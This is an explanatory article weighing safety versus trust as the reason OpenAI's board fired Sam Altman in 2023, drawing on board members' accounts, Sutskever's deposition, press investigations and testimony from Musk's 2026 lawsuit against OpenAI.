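- the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter;
- Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company;
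- he had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes;
- he had lied to other directors after her paper appeared, in order to push her off the board.

Altman always had an innocent explanation for each incident, she said, but eventually all four directors concluded that they could not believe him.

The ChatGPT example attracted the most attention but is probably the weakest. OpenAI had expected the chatbot to be a modest research preview, and the underlying model was already available to outside developers. Toner's own paper had made both points. A chief executive might reasonably have thought such a launch too minor to report, depending on what else the board was normally told.

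### Whether "doomers against boomers" is too simple

Journalists often called the two camps "doomers", who fear that AI may destroy humanity, and "boomers", who want its benefits quickly. The University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, which first appeared in The Scotsman on 22 November 2023, criticised this division as too simple. Both camps believe that AGI is close, while a third group doubts it and worries about harms that AI already causes, such as biased output, psychological strain on workers who filter training material, and environmental damage from computing. This criticism of the public debate is fair, but it is less relevant to the boardroom, where nobody is known to have argued for the third group's position.

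A bigger problem for the two-camps account is that the people at OpenAI did not fit neatly into either camp. Altman had written a blog post with Brockman and Sutskever in May 2023 calling for governance of AI systems more capable than humans, so he was hardly a boomer who opposed all restraint. Sutskever feared the technology but signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Shear favoured slow development but also insisted on commercialising OpenAI's models.

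Defenders of the safety explanation can reasonably reply that withholding safety information is itself a safety matter. Toner said the inaccurate information about safety processes made it basically impossible for the board to know how well they were working or what needed to change. A board responsible for safe AI cannot do its job without that knowledge, even if the company is cautious. This is also compatible with the WilmerHale finding, since directors can have no particular worry about a product and still be unable to tell whether they should worry.

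But this reply changes the safety explanation. Safety becomes the reason candour mattered so much, and the explanation no longer depends on Altman having moved too fast. Nothing in Toner's account suggests that the directors would have fired a chief executive who released products just as quickly but told them everything. Her list also includes an investment fund and a quarrel over a board seat, which have little to do with safety.

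The idea of a clash over safety nevertheless resurfaced in May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable future AI. Hetzner reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team, and that Leike had accused management of not giving it the promised resources. His complaint about priorities was much closer to the original safety explanation than Toner's account was. But he had not been on the board, and his experience doesn't show why four directors voted to fire Altman in November. Toner kept to her account, and in August 2024 the Financial Times quoted her in a headline as saying "it was about trust and accountability".

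### Wired's follow-up reporting

Wired's reporting after the crisis included two stories that concerned trust more than an AI apocalypse. In early December 2023, Business Insider's *OpenAI is paying out $51 million to a chip startup* (2023) credited Wired with revealing that OpenAI signed a letter of intent in 2019 to buy $51 million of chips from Rain AI. Altman had personally invested more than $1 million in the startup, which was designing chips modelled loosely on the brain. Data Center Dynamics also credited Wired and noted that Altman was already chief executive when OpenAI made the deal.

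The Decoder described how Altman's investment in Rain and OpenAI's letter could reinforce each other. Documents obtained by Wired for a $33 million funding round in April 2022 listed both as reasons to back the company. OpenAI's promise could therefore help raise money for a company in which its chief executive had a stake. That is a conflict of interest worth a board's attention, although the reports don't establish that Altman concealed it from the directors or that it contributed to the firing. The letter was not binding. The Information later reported that OpenAI never bought any of the chips, and that Rain almost completely shut down after failing to find a buyer.

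The other story, in January 2024, was about OpenAI's promise to let the public see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. DailyAI credited Wired with discovering that the company now withheld them. Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024) reports that OpenAI had repeated the promise in its tax filings, but when Wired asked for the documents, a spokesperson, Niko Felix, indicated that the policy had changed since 2022. Without the conflict-of-interest rules, outsiders could not easily judge how OpenAI handled investments such as Altman's stake in Rain. Two months later, OpenAI said in its announcement about the WilmerHale review that it was strengthening those rules.

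## What documents and sworn testimony later showed

Until 2025, most of what the public knew about the board's reasons came from Toner and from OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review. More detailed evidence followed. In March 2025, The Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a biography of Altman by its reporter Keach Hagey, who had interviewed dozens of insiders. On 1 October 2025, lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the charity's mission for profit. The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026, and the lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, later that month.

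### The safety approvals

A joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee, the deployment safety board, reviewed new models before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's excerpt, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

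Hagey reported a similar complaint about GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version that OpenAI announced shortly before the firing. Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said the model did not need to go through the committee, but the company's top lawyer denied saying so. Murati gave the same account under oath, in a video deposition that the jury saw on 6 May 2026. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and found that his version and Altman's "were not the same thing".

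Murati's testimony is the best evidence for this incident, because she was repeating what Altman and Kwon had told her directly. Hagey's version and the one in Sutskever's dossier add little, since Sutskever got the story from Murati and Hagey's version probably originated with her too. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had never asked Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

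These incidents come closer to supporting the safety explanation than anything else in Hagey's account, because they concern OpenAI's checks on its models. But each time, the complaint was that Altman had misreported or concealed what the committee had done. None of the accounts describes the directors trying to stop GPT-4 or slow its release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #12*, thought that skipping the review of GPT-4 Turbo was "not crazy" but that lying about the lawyer's opinion was unacceptable. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Schizer, the nonprofit expert whom Musk's side called, was asked to assume that the story was true and said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

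### The Startup Fund

Hagey also explained how the directors found out about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which Toner had mentioned in 2024. According to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that the fund's profits were not going to the investors who might have expected them. The board took months to establish that Altman himself owned the $175 million fund. The directors had believed it was part of OpenAI, according to TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, a write-up of an interview with Hagey.

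Altman said that he did not benefit from the fund and that he owned it only temporarily, for tax reasons. This does little to address the directors' complaint, which was that he had not told them he owned it. The fund has no obvious connection with AI safety, so the complaint supports only the trust explanation.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo also raised Altman's 2023 statement to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he confirmed holding one through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he ran when he co-founded OpenAI. There is no sign that this interest contributed to the firing, but it shows why his statements about money attracted attention.

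### Sutskever's dossier

The most important internal document is a 52-page memo about Altman that Sutskever sent to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley in the autumn of 2023. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had already been discussing Altman with the three independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Murati supplied most or all of those he used. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He told Molo that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination."

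Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

Much of the memo was about how Altman managed people. Altman had told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, Altman had promised each of them control of the research, and OpenAI lost months of work as a result. Another section accused him of subtle retaliation after Murati criticised him. In Hagey's account of that dispute, Altman brought a human resources representative to his one-to-one meetings with Murati for weeks, until she promised not to share certain information with the board.

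Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, focused much of her questioning on how little of this Sutskever had checked. The memo included a claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he had not asked Lightcap about it. The memo also named people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had spoken to them. He said he had "fully believed" Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the removal process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

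These admissions weaken the memo as proof of what Altman did. They matter less to the directors' motive, because the directors could have acted on information they believed but had not verified. The memo is strong evidence that their discussions before the vote were about Altman's honesty. Sutskever had some reason to be careful about criticising OpenAI, since he still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, but he did not withdraw the charge of lying.

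News reports give the dossier's length as either 52 or about 70 pages. The New Yorker used the higher figure for a collection that Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request. The accusation it quoted, of a consistent pattern of lying, is also on the first page of the 52-page memo, so the two at least overlap. The extra pages may be a second memo, about Brockman, which Sutskever testified he also sent to the board. MLex (2025) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld an order for Sutskever to hand over that memo and said the board had reviewed it before firing Altman. The memo would need to be about 18 pages long to explain the difference, but Sutskever did not give its length, so this is a guess.

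### A year of waiting

Sutskever testified in his deposition that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but he objected to the word "planning" because it had not been feasible. This differs from Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, which said he spent a year building the dossier. He was waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which came only after several directors had left in quick succession. His answer confirms that the 2023 departures gave the four directors their opportunity as well as the votes.

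Sutskever's account also casts doubt on the story of the two camps. If he remembered correctly, he was already thinking about replacing Altman by November 2022, a year before the firing. OpenAI released ChatGPT that month, and its success had not yet widened the divide between the company's researchers and its product teams. GPT-4, Q* and Toner's paper became points of dispute later, so they may have strengthened his view but cannot have been its origin.

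Toner testified that the board's process began when Sutskever contacted her with his concerns. In Hagey's account, he was so guarded at first that he only suggested she talk to Murati. The directors told him they had worried that Altman had sent him as a spy to test their loyalty.

Hagey also reports that the directors said so little after the firing largely to protect Murati, who had given them much of their information. According to Mowshowitz, they did not explain their reasons even to her, though they had just made her interim chief executive. Murati told the court that she had pressed board members for a fuller justification, so she seems not to have known how they had used the evidence she supplied.

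### The Anthropic proposal

Parts of Sutskever's deposition support the safety explanation. He said that on the weekend after the firing, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. His sworn account differs from press reports in 2023, which said that Dario Amodei had refused to discuss a merger.

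Three directors were therefore at least open to giving OpenAI to a rival that Toner's paper had praised for its caution. That is consistent with the board caring a great deal about safety. But this was after the firing, when they urgently needed someone to run the company, so it is better evidence of whom they trusted to run it than of why they had dismissed Altman.

Eddy raised this episode and also asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy and the family ties between Holden Karnofsky, its former head, and Anthropic's founders. These questions suited OpenAI, because a jury might be less troubled by Altman's conduct if the directors seemed to favour a competitor.

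When asked about Toner's paper, Sutskever said he had found it a strange thing for a director to publish and "not far from obviously inappropriate". At one point he had supported removing Toner from the board. Sutskever voted to fire Altman but had largely agreed with him about the paper, which weakens the claim that it caused the firing.

This also makes the quarrel over McCauley look more serious. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. If Sutskever was already in favour, McCauley's vote could have been the last one needed.

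### The New Yorker and the missing report

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their New Yorker investigation on 6 April 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quoted Farrow as saying they had interviewed more than 100 people and reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos. The memos included some from Sutskever and some from Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic well before the firing. Complaints about Altman's honesty therefore predated the board's dispute with him, although Amodei now runs a direct competitor.

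Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that some directors concluded from the memos that Altman's job "entrusted him with the future of humanity" and that he could not be trusted with it. This fits Toner's earlier point that the board could not oversee safety without reliable information.

The New Yorker also raised doubts about the WilmerHale review, for which OpenAI never released a written report. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a passage in which a person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Mowshowitz interpreted the article as showing that the review looked narrowly for possible crimes and never properly examined Altman's past conduct. If he is right, the lawyers' view that this conduct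 did not require dismissal should carry less weight. Their finding that the board acted from a loss of trust is better supported, because the directors later gave the same reason under oath.

Altman replied in a blog post on 11 April, the day after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He called the article "inflammatory", Kotova reported for the business news site Oninvest, but also apologised to people he had hurt. AIChief quoted him as saying he was "not proud of handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board". He blamed some of his mistakes on a tendency to avoid conflict. That could explain telling two colleagues what each wanted to hear, but it less easily explains the claim about McCauley, which was likely to start a conflict.

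### What the directors told the jury

Toner and McCauley both testified by video. Toner said no single event had led to the firing and that the directors had talked of "a pattern of behavior", according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior executives. She also said the board was hearing that other people at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty.

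McCauley also raised safety, testifying that the directors were increasingly unsure that they were exercising meaningful oversight of the business at a time when the stakes were about to get "a lot higher".

Toner repeated that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and Daily Journal quoted her as saying that she was used to directors not being informed. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, supported her account, testifying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released the chatbot without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). If so, the directors took the launch seriously, even though OpenAI expected little from the product. Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness.

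Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos" and of telling different people opposite things, but said she had still wanted him to remain chief executive. Nadella could say little about the board's motive because the directors had never given him a clear answer.

Sutskever testified on 11 May. He confirmed that he had written the memo and said he had later backed Altman's return to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Wired reported in its headline that he stood by his role in the firing, which is compatible with the regret he expressed in 2023. In his deposition, he said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view on the GPT-4 Turbo matter.

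The trial tested the two explanations unevenly. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to distrust Altman, so they had good reason to draw out testimony about lying, and Gonzalez Rogers had told them that existential risk was outside the scope of the case. Both sides still claimed to be defending safety. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk presented himself as the guardian of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman said that only a for-profit structure could raise the money to develop safe and powerful AI. That argument was about how to fund the company, which the directors' testimony about the firing hardly addressed. Their testimony also matched what a person familiar with their thinking had told Axios in November 2023, before Musk sued.

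### Altman's denial and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May. Molo told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all sworn that he had lied to or misled them. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. He also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

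Sworn testimony from four witnesses is strong evidence against a general denial, but the witnesses did not all observe the same events independently. Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and the directors relied on both of them. Their agreement is better evidence of what the board believed when it voted than of whether each accusation was true.

On 18 May 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit found for OpenAI and its executives because he had sued after the legal deadline. His claims concerned OpenAI's move towards profit, and the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board or why the directors fired him.
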